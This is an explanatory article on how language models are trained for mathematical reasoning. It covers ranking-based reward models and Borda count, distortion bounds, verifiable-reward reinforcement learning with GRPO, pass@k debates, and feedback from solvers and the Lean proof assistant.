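| Strategy | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total value | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3 |

The last column uses Borda count, a voting rule that here gives the best strategy on each question two points, the next one point and the worst none. C has the highest total value, but it never comes first, and A beats it by 4 points to 3.

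If the model could recognise question 3, it would use A for the first two questions and B for the third, for a total of 3. The rankings would be enough to find that solution. They fail here because the model has to use one strategy for all three questions, so the best choice depends on how much each strategy gains or loses on each question.

A more sophisticated rule than Borda count wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose C's answers were worth 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1 instead. The ranking on every question would be the same as before, but C's total would be 1.3, so A would be the best choice. A training method that uses only rankings has to make the same choice in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one of them.

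### Why reward models follow Borda count

Ordinary reward models behave much like Borda count. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that standard preference learning ranks answers by Borda count when the reward model isn't given information that affects the annotators' choices, such as who is choosing. In the three-question example, the hidden information is which question the model is answering.

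Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. When a reward model based on the Bradley–Terry formula fits the data as well as possible, the score $r_y$ of each answer $y$ satisfies

$$\underset{z}{\text{average}}\ \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_y-r_z)}} \;=\; \underset{z}{\text{average}}\ P(y \succ z)$$

where $z$ runs over the answers that $y$ is compared with. The right-hand side is the share of comparisons that $y$ wins, which is its Borda score on a scale from 0 to 1. The left-hand side is the share that the reward model predicts, and it rises with $r_y$. An answer that wins more often must therefore get a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each answer any score, so a real reward model follows the rule only approximately.

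Halpern and colleagues note that Borda count usually favours compromises, which are widely acceptable, over answers with narrower but stronger support. C is a compromise, and it loses only narrowly to A. Suppose the developer adds strategy D, worth 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4, and strategy E, worth 0.7, 0.7 and 0.3. Both are worse than C on every question, but they push A further down the ranking on question 3. C now wins by 9 points to 8, although nothing about A or C has changed. Near-duplicates can therefore change the outcome, and language models produce many of them because they can word the same answer in many ways.

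### How large the loss can be

Economists and computer scientists who study voting measure this kind of loss by distortion, the best achievable average value divided by the average value actually achieved. In the three-question example, the distortion is 2.3/2, or 1.15. Zhao and colleagues prove that it can be much larger. For any pre-trained model with $m$ strategies, and any training method that uses only rankings, there is some set of values for which

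$$\text{distortion} \;\geq\; c\sqrt{m}$$

where $c$ is a fixed constant. The result assumes that there are far more questions than strategies or internal categories.

A simplified version of the proof, with 100 strategies and a model that treats all questions alike, goes like this:

1. Divide the questions into ten equal groups. Strategy 1 ranks first in group 1, strategy 2 in group 2, and so on. The other strategies follow in a fixed order.
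2. The training method sees these rankings and settles on one strategy or a random mixture. The model must use at least one of the ten favourites no more than 10% of the time. Call it strategy 7.
3. Now choose the values. In group 7, strategy 7 is worth 1 and the others almost nothing. In the other groups, every strategy is worth about 0.01, with tiny differences that preserve the rankings.

Always using strategy 7 would give an average value of about 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109. The trained model gets at most about 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.019, so the distortion is at least 5.7. The harder part of the full proof is showing that the questions can be grouped so that no categories the model could learn separate the groups well.

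The theorem describes a worst case, since its proof sets the values after the training method's choice is fixed. It doesn't show that the values of real mathematical answers are nearly as unfavourable. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) studies the case where an answer's value is a weighted sum of its features. The possible loss can then depend on the number of features instead of the number of candidate answers, which may be far larger.

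### Does training only choose among existing strategies?

Zhao and colleagues support their picture of training with three findings. Models improve even when trained on flawed reasoning traces, reinforcement learning can work with a single example, and pre-trained models already show behaviours such as backtracking (returning to an earlier step to check or change it). But researchers disagree about how far this picture holds. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can create new abilities by strengthening simple skills until the model can combine them. If so, the set of strategies isn't fixed, and it is unclear what number to put under the square root.

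The basic conclusion doesn't depend on this dispute. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove a similar result without any assumption about strategies. They consider two models that differ on only two prompts, each better on one of them. Two developers could rank the answers to each prompt identically but want different models because they disagree about which prompt matters more.

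This proof requires only that the developer can't have both improvements at once. Training seems to involve such trade-offs. When Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 test examples through a run of direct preference optimisation, the overall loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the examples rose. A higher loss on an example means that the model fits that preference less well, though it doesn't necessarily mean that the model's answer got worse.

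### Two correct answers, one with backtracking

Zhao and colleagues think that rankings are especially bad at encouraging careful reasoning. Backtracking makes an answer longer and helps only if the model has made a mistake. A model can't reliably tell in advance whether it has made one, so it may do best to backtrack often. The researchers found that the great majority of backtracking by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 on ten reasoning problems served no purpose. An annotator who judges answers one at a time can reasonably prefer a direct solution, even if a model that never backtracked would make more mistakes overall.

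To test this, the researchers used Gemini 2.0 Flash to write ten answers to each question. According to the paper's appendix, they took 50 questions from MATH and 50 from LiveBench, a more varied test. Where possible, they picked two correct answers to the same question, one with backtracking and one without, and asked another model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which was better. They gave Gemini 2.0 Pro either instructions closely modelled on those for InstructGPT's human annotators or a short request to pick the better answer.

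| Pairs compared | Instructions | MATH: direct / backtracking preferred | LiveBench: direct / backtracking preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest direct, longest backtracking | Standard | 78% / 22% | 52% / 41% |
| Shortest direct, longest backtracking | Short | 94% / 6% | 70% / 30% |
| Shortest of each | Standard | 72% / 28% | 56% / 44% |
| Shortest of each | Short | 78% / 22% | 70% / 30% |

The judge preferred the direct answer in every condition, but by widely varying margins. The original pairs exaggerated the difference in length, and the preference on MATH weakened when the researchers compared the shortest answer of each kind. The sample was also small. The LiveBench percentages match counts out of 27, so the 52% to 41% split was probably 14 choices to 11. The researchers had set Gemini 2.0 Flash to give unusually random answers, which may have made the backtracking answers messier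 than usual. People often favour polished answers too, but this experiment doesn't show how often they would make the same choices as the judge.

Whether such a preference would discourage backtracking depends on how much accuracy backtracking adds. Suppose a direct strategy gets 70 of 100 questions right, and a backtracking strategy gets the same 70 plus 15 more. The annotator always prefers a right answer to a wrong one, so backtracking wins those 15 comparisons. If the annotator prefers the direct answer on 78% of the 70 questions that both get right, the direct strategy wins by about 55 comparisons to 30, leaving out the 15 questions that both get wrong. Training would then favour the less accurate strategy. With the LiveBench split of 52% to 41%, backtracking would win by about 44 to 36.

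If the annotator could call two right answers a tie, backtracking would win by 15 to 0. When an answer is worth either 1 or 0, rankings with ties contain everything a developer needs to compare strategies, because a preferred answer must have earned 1 and the other 0, and ties don't affect the comparison. As a similar workaround, Zhao and colleagues suggest telling annotators to declare a tie unless one answer is significantly better. They note that this suits only tasks where a coarse measure, such as success or failure, is good enough.

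### When mistakes carry information

Rankings from an annotator who makes mistakes can reveal more than error-free rankings. If people confuse two answers more often when the answers are close in value, the error rate shows roughly how large the gap is.

In the three-question example, suppose the annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model, with each strategy's score equal to 5 times its value. The annotator picks A over C only 62% of the time on each of the first two questions, but picks C over A 92% of the time on the third. If each strategy's points are the sum of its chances of winning each comparison, C has 3.7 points and A has 3.3, so Borda count now picks C, the best strategy. If the scores are 20 times the values, the annotator makes fewer mistakes, and A wins again, 3.8 to 3.2.

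Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, explain that enough repeated comparisons of this kind from one person would reveal the differences in value between all the answers. When the comparisons come from a mixture of people with different preferences, some loss can be unavoidable. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, show how large it can get under Borda count. If values lie between 0 and 1 and $\beta$ is the number that multiplies them, then

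$$\text{distortion} \;\leq\; \beta\,\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

For β = 5, the limit is about 5.1 regardless of the number of candidates. It rises as β grows and mistakes become rarer. The same mathematics applies if we replace people with questions and the model has to use one strategy for all of them, so this kind of noise would prevent losses from growing with the number of strategies.

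These results depend on exactly how the chance of a mistake relates to the answers' values. Zhao and colleagues also consider a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which the chance of choosing an answer is its value divided by the sum of the two values. An annotator would then pick an answer worth 0.9 over one worth 0.1 in 90% of comparisons, and would pick an answer worth 0.009 over one worth 0.001 just as often. The error rate no longer indicates how large the difference in value is, and the worst-case loss can grow in proportion to the number of strategies.

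In mathematics, error rates probably depend more on how easy a flaw is to see than on how much it matters. Nearly every annotator would notice a misspelt word in the last line of a proof, but many would miss a theorem used outside its conditions. Whitfill and Slocum point out that real datasets usually contain only one comparison of each pair, which is too few to estimate an error rate. Halpern and colleagues mention response times as another possible sign of how strong a preference is, but a slow response to proofs might only mean that they were hard to read.

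### Adding a few absolute scores

A developer can learn the size of a difference more directly by asking for it. Rankings are ordinal feedback, which gives only an order, while cardinal feedback gives amounts that a developer can compare and add up across questions. In the three-question example, suppose the developer knows that the best answer to each question is worth 1 and the worst is worth 0. Scoring C's three answers is then enough to show that C is the best strategy.

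More generally, Zhao and colleagues cite a voting method that combines rankings with a few scores and keeps the distortion below a fixed constant. The number of scores it needs for each question grows with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. A million strategies would therefore require about four times as many scores as 1,000, whereas the worst-case loss from rankings alone would grow at least about 32-fold under the square-root formula. The scores could be flags on especially poor answers or estimates of how much better one answer is than another.

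Whitfill and Slocum tried the second approach on ordinary chatbot conversations. Five labellers gave more than 25,000 judgements of how much they would pay to replace one answer with another. They reported that this took roughly 6–10% longer than only choosing the better answer. In a small test, the researchers asked labellers to choose between two models that differed on only three prompts. Training with the amounts favoured the preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for training with choices alone. The labellers never paid any money, and the study didn't test whether people can say how much they would pay to fix a gap in a proof.

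People's scores can also be unreliable. Ghafouri and colleagues describe research in which people choose one option but rate the rejected one higher. In their own analysis of existing data, removing the most inconsistent annotators moved average ratings by 13 points on a 100-point scale. These judgements mostly concerned values rather than correctness.

A right-or-wrong label avoids much of this difficulty because it is an absolute score. A 1 or a 0 means the same thing on every question, so a developer can add the labels up. In the 100-question example, the backtracking strategy scores 85 and the direct one scores 70, and nobody needs to compare their answers. The labels can still be mistaken, and they have no value between 0 and 1 for a nearly complete proof or a clumsy explanation.

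A developer who also cares about style could add a small bonus for the preferred answer whenever both are right. With the 78% preference for direct answers, the direct strategy would earn this bonus about 39 more times than the backtracking strategy. If each bonus were worth more than about 0.38 of a correct answer, the direct strategy would again score higher, despite getting 15 fewer questions right.

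## How does training work when a program can check the answer?

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a developer has the model attempt each problem several times, then trains it to favour the attempts that pass an automatic check. People still have to supply the problems and reference answers, but they don't have to judge the model's attempts, which removes most of the labelling cost. RLVR has made models much better at mathematics, though researchers disagree about whether it gives them new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable.

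### From eight attempts to an update

For the earlier fraction problem, whose reference answer is 14, one round of training could go like this:

1. The model writes eight solutions, which differ because it picks each word partly at random.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each solution. In the setup in *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the model puts this answer in a box so that the program can find it.
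3. The program tests whether the extracted answer is equivalent to the reference answer. It should accept "14", "14.0" and "28/2".
4. Solutions that pass get a reward of 1, and the others get 0.
5. A reinforcement learning algorithm makes solutions with above-average rewards more probable and those with below-average rewards less probable.

The polished solution that ends with x = 7 now gets 0, and the clumsy trial-and-error solution gets 1. Presentation no longer affects the score, but neither does the quality of the reasoning, so the solution that multiplied 2 by 7 for no reason also gets 1.

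The usual algorithm for the last step, according to *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026), is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It compares each solution's reward $r_i$ with the other rewards in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward, $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of its rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The result, $A_i$, is called the advantage.

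If two of the eight solutions are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right solution then has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. The table gives the advantages for other results.

| Right solutions out of 8 | Advantage of each right solution | Advantage of each wrong solution |
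|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success on a hard problem therefore gets a large boost, and a rare failure on an easy problem gets a large penalty.

GRPO applies a solution's advantage to every token in it. Let $\rho$ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the solution. For each token, the algorithm tries to increase

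$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\ 1-\delta,\ 1+\delta)\,A\big)$$

where "clip" keeps $\rho$ within the stated limits. With an advantage of 1.73 and a $\delta$ of 0.2, this quantity stops growing at about 2.08, when the token has become 20% more probable. The limit stops one batch of solutions from changing the model too much. Many versions also penalise the model for drifting too far from its starting point.

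All the tokens in a solution share one advantage, so a bad step in a correct solution becomes more probable along with the good ones. Over many solutions, good steps should still gain more, since they appear more often in correct solutions.

### When every attempt gets the same reward

If all eight solutions are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is 0 and the rewards don't change the model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model is most likely to learn nothing from the hardest problems, even though they could teach it the most.

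This happens often when a problem is far too hard or too easy. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, all eight attempts fail in about 92% of groups. Even with 64 attempts per group, about 53% of groups contain no success. A problem the model solves 99% of the time is equally uninformative, because all eight attempts succeed in about 92% of groups. At a success rate of 50%, fewer than 1% of groups give no signal. Developers therefore need problems of intermediate difficulty and have to replace them as the model improves.

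An annotator reading eight failed attempts might still notice, for example, that one has the right idea and a small mistake at the end. A program that checks only the final answer gives that attempt the same score as one that makes no sense.

### Preference pairs without annotators

Developers can also keep preference training but use the program's check to build the pairs. In *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback*, Jiao, Guo and colleagues (2024) sampled several solutions to each problem and paired those that passed with those that failed, labelling the passing solution "chosen". If two of eight solutions pass, there are 2 × 6 = 12 possible pairs. Direct preference optimisation can then train on these pairs as it would on pairs labelled by people.

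These pairs never set two right answers against each other, so they leave out the annotators' preferences among correct solutions.

Reference answers can be expensive too, so Jiao and colleagues tried replacing them with answers from a stronger model, GPT-4o, or with the majority answer among the trained model's own solutions. If five of eight solutions to the fraction problem end with 14, 14 becomes the reference answer. But if five make the same expansion error and end with 7, training will favour the wrong solutions. The researchers found the vote more reliable when a larger share of the solutions agreed.

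They tested both substitutes on Mathstral-7B, which scored 58.3% on MATH. Training it to imitate GPT-4o's solutions raised its score to 61.4%, and preference pairs based on GPT-4o's answers raised it to 66.7%. Two rounds with majority votes then raised it to 68.6%, and a third did not improve it further. Most of the improvement therefore came from the steps that used GPT-4o, the stronger model. For Llama-3.1-8B, majority voting contributed more. Pairs based on GPT-4o's answers raised its score from 53.8% to 55.0%, and five rounds of voting raised it to 57.8%.

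Tests that are often wrong can still be useful for training if there are enough of them. For programming problems, Jiao and colleagues generated test inputs and took the most common output of the model's own programs as correct. Only 63% of these tests agreed with a known correct program. Yet training on them gave 17.4% accuracy on APPS, a set of programming problems, compared with 16.9% for training on the dataset's own tests. The researchers generated about ten tests per problem, while the dataset had about five. When they cut their tests to about five per problem, accuracy fell to 14.8%, lower than before this stage of training.

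In *PORT*, Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024) damaged correct worked solutions from GSM8K instead of checking the model's attempts. They replaced the digits in a step with random ones, so that 5x = 6x − 14 might become 3x = 9x − 52. They labelled the original step "chosen" and the damaged one "rejected".

Training on these pairs raised one model's accuracy on GSM8K from 55.4% to 58.9%, and on a harder set of algebra problems from 30.7% to 35.0%. But random digits are cruder than a model's usual mistakes. The researchers also tried using a weaker model's next step as the rejected one, which gives more natural errors but risks rejecting a correct step.

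### Logic puzzles without limit

Most mathematics datasets depend on people to write the problems, but a program can generate logic puzzles together with their solutions. In knights-and-knaves puzzles, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. *Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two people. Zoey says, "Oliver is not a knight." Oliver says, "Oliver is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave." The table lists every possible combination of knights and knaves.

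| Zoey | Oliver | Zoey's statement | Oliver's statement | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Knight | False | False | No |
| Knight | Knave | True | True | No |
| Knave | Knight | False | True | Yes |
| Knave | Knave | True | False | No |

Only the third row fits the rules, so Zoey is a knave and Oliver is a knight. Each extra person doubles the number of combinations, but there are still only 256 with eight people. A generator can make the puzzles harder by adding people or complicating their statements. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) generated 20,000 puzzles of this kind.

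Xie, Gao and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on fewer than 5,000 puzzles, each with three to seven people. A fully correct answer earned 2 points, a wrong one lost 1.5, and a missing or unreadable one lost 2. Another point depended on the format. The model's average accuracy on new puzzles rose from 19% to 89%. On puzzles with eight people, a size not used in training, accuracy rose from 1% to 67%.

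GRPO did worst of the three algorithms that the researchers compared. PPO, an older algorithm that trains a second network to estimate the expected reward, was the most accurate but much slower. The researchers chose the third, REINFORCE++.

The model's scores also rose on two American school mathematics competitions, by 125% on the difficult AIME and by 38% on the easier AMC. These are relative gains, so a 125% increase from a low score may mean only a few more problems solved.

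A later study, *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues, 2026), examines this transfer in more detail. The researchers used four kinds of grid puzzle, including Bridges, in which the player connects islands. They started with a 7-billion-parameter model whose earlier training had included mathematics, and they added no more mathematics.

The model initially solved none of the test puzzles, so almost every group of attempts would have failed. The researchers therefore first trained it to imitate correct solutions from a DeepSeek model. They then used reinforcement learning, with partial credit for partly correct grids. In a second version, they gave a bonus to correct solutions containing text to which the model had assigned low probability before reinforcement learning.

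The table shows results on Bridges and two sets of competition problems. Pass@1 is the average accuracy of a single attempt, and pass@32 is the share of problems the model solves at least once in 32 attempts.

| Training so far | Bridges, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@32 | OlymMATH-Hard, pass@1 | OlymMATH-Hard, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 9.4% | 34.0% | 1.5% | 16% |
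| Imitation | 28.0% | 27.0% | 73.1% | 2.7% | 23% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 79.5% | 29.6% | 75.4% | 2.8% | 29% |
| The same, with the bonus | 46.0% | 28.5% | 76.7% | 3.2% | 36% |

Practice on puzzles clearly helped with mathematics, but on AIME nearly all of the gain came from imitation. On OlymMATH-Hard, reinforcement learning barely changed the accuracy of a single attempt, though the share of problems the model solved at least once rose from 23% to 29%. That set has only 100 problems, so the rise is six problems, and some may have been lucky guesses. The researchers also used mathematics scores to choose which saved version of the bonus-trained model to report, so the last row may overstate its performance.

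The bonus was meant to prevent a side effect of ordinary reinforcement learning, which had made the model 80% less likely to backtrack on OlymMATH-Hard, perhaps because its first approach to a puzzle was usually right. With the bonus, backtracking returned to its earlier level.

### From Tülu 3 to standard practice

Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI coined the term RLVR in 2024 in their paper on Tülu 3, a family of open models. The method became famous in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct final answers and for following a required format, but did not grade its reasoning, according to *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026).

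DeepSeek's researchers avoided learned reward models for this training because a model could learn to exploit them during a long run. Retraining the reward model would also have taken more computing power and complicated the process. Their model began to check and reconsider its own work, although they did not directly reward it for doing so.

By October 2026, Zhang, Lu and colleagues were describing RLVR as a standard way to turn a pre-trained model into a strong mathematical reasoner, in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026). But learned rewards can do surprisingly well even in mathematics. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared RLVR on mathematics with training on chat, where a reward model scored the answers without seeing reference answers. The model's accuracy on MATH rose from 71.6% to 79.8% with RLVR and to 79.2% with chat training. RLVR had a clearer advantage on AIME, where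 it reached 14.3%, compared with 11.7% for chat training.

If training on chat improves mathematics this much, some of the improvement probably comes from better use of what the model already knew.

### New abilities or old ones?

To find out whether RLVR adds abilities, researchers often give the original model many more attempts. If its chance of solving a problem in one attempt is $p$, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts is

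$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k at the same time, as in this made-up example with two problems:

| | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far better in normal use, but it can no longer solve problem B.

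Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that RLVR-trained models in several families solved more problems than the original models when each had one attempt or a few per problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and then overtook them. On one benchmark, with 128 attempts per problem, a 32-billion-parameter model's solve rate was about 9 percentage points higher before RLVR than after it.

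With so many attempts, a model could reach some answers by luck, so the researchers read the correct solutions to 25 GSM8K problems that the original model rarely solved. For 24 of the problems, at least one solution contained valid reasoning. They concluded that RLVR makes models find good solutions more efficiently but doesn't give them new ways to reason.

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, offers a mathematical explanation. Like Zhao and colleagues in their work on rankings, Liu treats the model as a fixed set of strategies, each used with some probability. The probabilities must add up to 1, so making one strategy more likely makes others less likely. If each strategy is the only way to solve some problems, any gain in average accuracy must reduce the chance of solving at least one problem.

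Without that condition, the model can avoid the loss. If one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, the model can switch to it without doing worse on any of them. Because Liu assumes a fixed set of strategies, the theorem can't show whether training creates new ones.

Two experiments from October 2026 looked more closely at where the gains come from. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 published models with the versions they had started from, using problems in mathematics and physics. The starting models could already write long reasoning traces. Yang divided each change in accuracy into three parts:

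- **Finishing:** the model reaches an answer before it runs out of tokens.
- **Reliability:** the model is right more often when it does finish.
- **Reach:** the model solves problems that its earlier version got wrong in all eight attempts. Yang subtracted the reverse cases, to allow for luck.

When the token limit was tight, most of the change came from the trained models finishing more of their answers. When the original model had enough room to finish, the gain came mainly from solving problems it could already solve more consistently. Solving problems that the original model could not solve added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four problem sets. Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, and only 3.5% of these apparent advances held up under further sampling or reading.

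Zhang, Lu and colleagues studied one 4-billion-parameter model in more detail. RLVR raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. But with 256 attempts per problem, the original and trained models scored almost the same, 61.6% and 61.4%.

The researchers then let the original model write the solutions but replaced its next token with the trained model's choice wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed. They replaced only about 4% of the tokens, yet accuracy rose to 18.4%, which recovered about nine-tenths of the gain from RLVR. Only making the original model begin with "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered about a third of the gain.

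Other tests suggest that RLVR teaches more than a few verbal habits. Forcing the original model to write "Wait" at set points, in imitation of the trained model's pauses, reduced its accuracy to 4.5%. Favouring solutions to which the original model already assigned high probability did not consistently improve results on AIME. The trained model had apparently learned which choice to make at particular points, and each choice affected everything that followed.

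The mixture of the two models also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, more than the trained model. But its lead over the original model could be due to chance, and the researchers say their results don't show that RLVR creates new reasoning paths.

Evidence for new abilities comes mainly from tasks that require a model to combine skills. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than in their training problems and found solutions with unfamiliar structures. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems into longer ones and trained models on them. On problems made from three parts, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 69.4%, compared with 40.3% after ordinary RLVR. But these scores are averages over single attempts,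 so the gain could come from greater reliability rather than a new ability.

Other experiments on combining skills were less successful. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on each of two skills after reinforcement learning but usually failed on problems that required both. Accuracy stayed near zero in most cases when a problem needed a new kind of strategy. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning could extend two-part solutions to longer chains, but only if the model had first seen some two-part examples. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model had the separate skills.

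The evidence so far suggests that ordinary RLVR mostly makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce. Training on suitable combinations of skills may help them find solutions they could not produce before. These experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the results may not hold for commercial developers' much larger training runs.

The disagreement is also partly about what counts as an ability. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts can in a sense already solve it, but few users would try that many times. If training raises its success rate to one in two, users can usually get a solution within a few attempts, which wasn't practical before.

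Cai and colleagues increased the share of problems that a model could solve within 256 attempts (pass@256), but they used a stronger model's solutions as well as a program that checks answers. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems that the model rarely or never solved, trained it on the stronger model's solutions to them, and then returned to GRPO. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. When every attempt at a problem fails, the developer may still need a worked solution from a person or a better model.

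## What do solvers and proof assistants add?

Solvers and proof assistants can check the steps of an argument as well as its final answer, so they can replace some human step labels. They work only on arguments written in a formal language, and somebody still has to check that the formal version has the intended meaning. Translating arguments into a formal language used to be slow and expensive, but in 2026 teams of AI agents did it for some of the longest proofs in mathematics within weeks.

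### From a certificate to a reward for each token

Jha, Jana and colleagues (2024), in *RLSF*, give the difficulty of collecting human preference data as one reason for their method, reinforcement learning via symbolic feedback. It relies on certificates, which are outputs from a tool that show why an object is correct or where it fails. A compiler's error messages are one example, and a solver's proof that some constraints can't all hold is another. Training repeats four steps:

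1. The model writes something in a formal language, such as a program, an equation or the code for a molecule.
2. A tool checks it and returns a certificate.
3. A reward function turns the certificate into a list of numbers, one for each token.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm uses these numbers to update the model.

GRPO gives every token in a solution the same advantage, but here the tokens in a faulty line can get a lower reward than the others.

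In one experiment, models turned line-by-line descriptions of programs into C++ code. If $r$ is the share of tests that the program passes, then

$$\text{reward for a token} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the compiler finds an error in its line} \\ 1 + r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A program that doesn't compile can't pass any tests, so its $r$ is 0. If a 15-line program has an error in line 6, the tokens in that line get 0 and the rest get 1. If the model later writes a version that compiles and passes six of ten tests, every token gets 1.6. Failed tests show that there is a mistake but not where it is, so the reward is then no more precise than a single score for the whole program.

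The table shows the results for CodeGemma, a Google model with 2 billion parameters.

| Training | Programs that compile | Average share of tests passed | Programs that pass every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating correct programs | 11.3% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, then a yes/no reward | 54.9% | 24.7% | 12.8% |
| The same, then token rewards | 64.0% | 41.3% | 28.8% |

Jha and colleagues credit the improvement in the last row to the finer feedback. But the yes/no reward depended only on whether the program compiled, while the token rewards also depended on the tests, so some of the improvement may come from the tests.

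### The Game of 24

A second experiment, using the Game of 24, gives a cleaner comparison. In this game, a player adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides four numbers to make 24, using each once. With 3, 5, 6 and 8, one solution is 3 × 8 × (6 − 5).

The models played by tree search. At each stage, the model proposed several next calculations, rated the results and kept the best five. During training, a computer algebra system checked the proposals. Correct tokens received a reward of 1 and incorrect tokens received 0. The end-of-response marker received 1 only if the whole response was correct. A model that proposed "3 × 8 = 24" and "5 + 6 = 12" could therefore be rewarded for the first calculation but not the second.

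Jha and colleagues tested the models on 100 games, using the same kind of search before and after training.

| Model | Before training | After a yes/no reward | After token rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 1% | 1% | 26% |
| Gemma (2 billion parameters) | 2% | 1% | 17% |

Llama 2 had the largest gain, rising 25 percentage points from 1% to 26%. Before training, it had scored 5% when asked for an answer without search, so its gain over its best untrained result was 21 points. GPT-4, a much larger model of the same period, solved 69% of the games using tree search with no extra training.

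The yes/no reward probably failed because these models almost never succeeded, so nearly every response got 0. Token rewards give a model credit for the parts of a response it gets right.

A step can be arithmetically correct without helping to solve the problem. With the same four numbers, 5 + 8 = 13 is true, but no combination of 3, 6 and 13 makes 24. A tool that checks only the arithmetic would reward that step as much as a useful one.

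### When can a tool give this feedback?

Jha and colleagues set two conditions for using their method on a reasoning task. The final output must be in a formal language, which rules out ordinary English proofs. The tool must also be able to evaluate segments of the output, such as lines, words or characters, rather than return only "right" or "wrong". Part of their own chemistry experiments did not meet this second condition. When a proposed set of starting chemicals lacked an atom that the product needed, no particular token was wrong, so they penalized the whole answer.

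Even when both conditions hold, the tool checks only the formal problem it receives. In *Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability*, Orvalho, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5 to schedule six jobs on one machine. Some jobs had to come before others, and each had a preferred deadline. GPT-5.5's own schedule put job 1 at time 2 and job 2 at time 5, although job 2 had to come before job 1. When the model instead wrote a program that passed the constraints to a solver, the resulting schedule obeyed every ordering rule and missed only one deadline, which no schedule could have met.

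The task also required choosing the earliest of any equally good schedules. The solver's schedule leaves the first time slot empty, even though every job could move one slot earlier without causing more missed deadlines, so GPT-5.5's program probably left out this rule. As Orvalho and colleagues explain, the solver guarantees the best solution only to the problem as the model encoded it.

### What a proof assistant checks

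A proof assistant is software that checks every inference in a proof written in its formal language. In Lean, the best-known proof assistant, a person or model usually writes the proof as a series of commands called tactics. Each tactic changes the goal, the statement still to be proved, and the proof is complete when no goals remain.

*LeanReasoner* (Jiang, Fonseca and Cohen, 2024) illustrates this with a cat called Hudson. The given facts are that Hudson is a cat and that cats often meow, and the goal is to show that Hudson often meows. The first tactic applies the rule about meowing to Hudson, which changes the goal to showing that Hudson is a cat. That is a given fact, so a second tactic can finish the proof. If a model instead tried to use the rule that all cats are animals, Lean would reject the tactic because the rule's conclusion doesn't match the goal.

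Lean converts the tactics into a fully detailed proof. A small core program called the kernel then checks whether each inference follows from the rules of Lean's logic, its axioms and previously checked results. Fatigue, skimming and confident writing can affect a human reader's judgment, but they don't affect the kernel's check.

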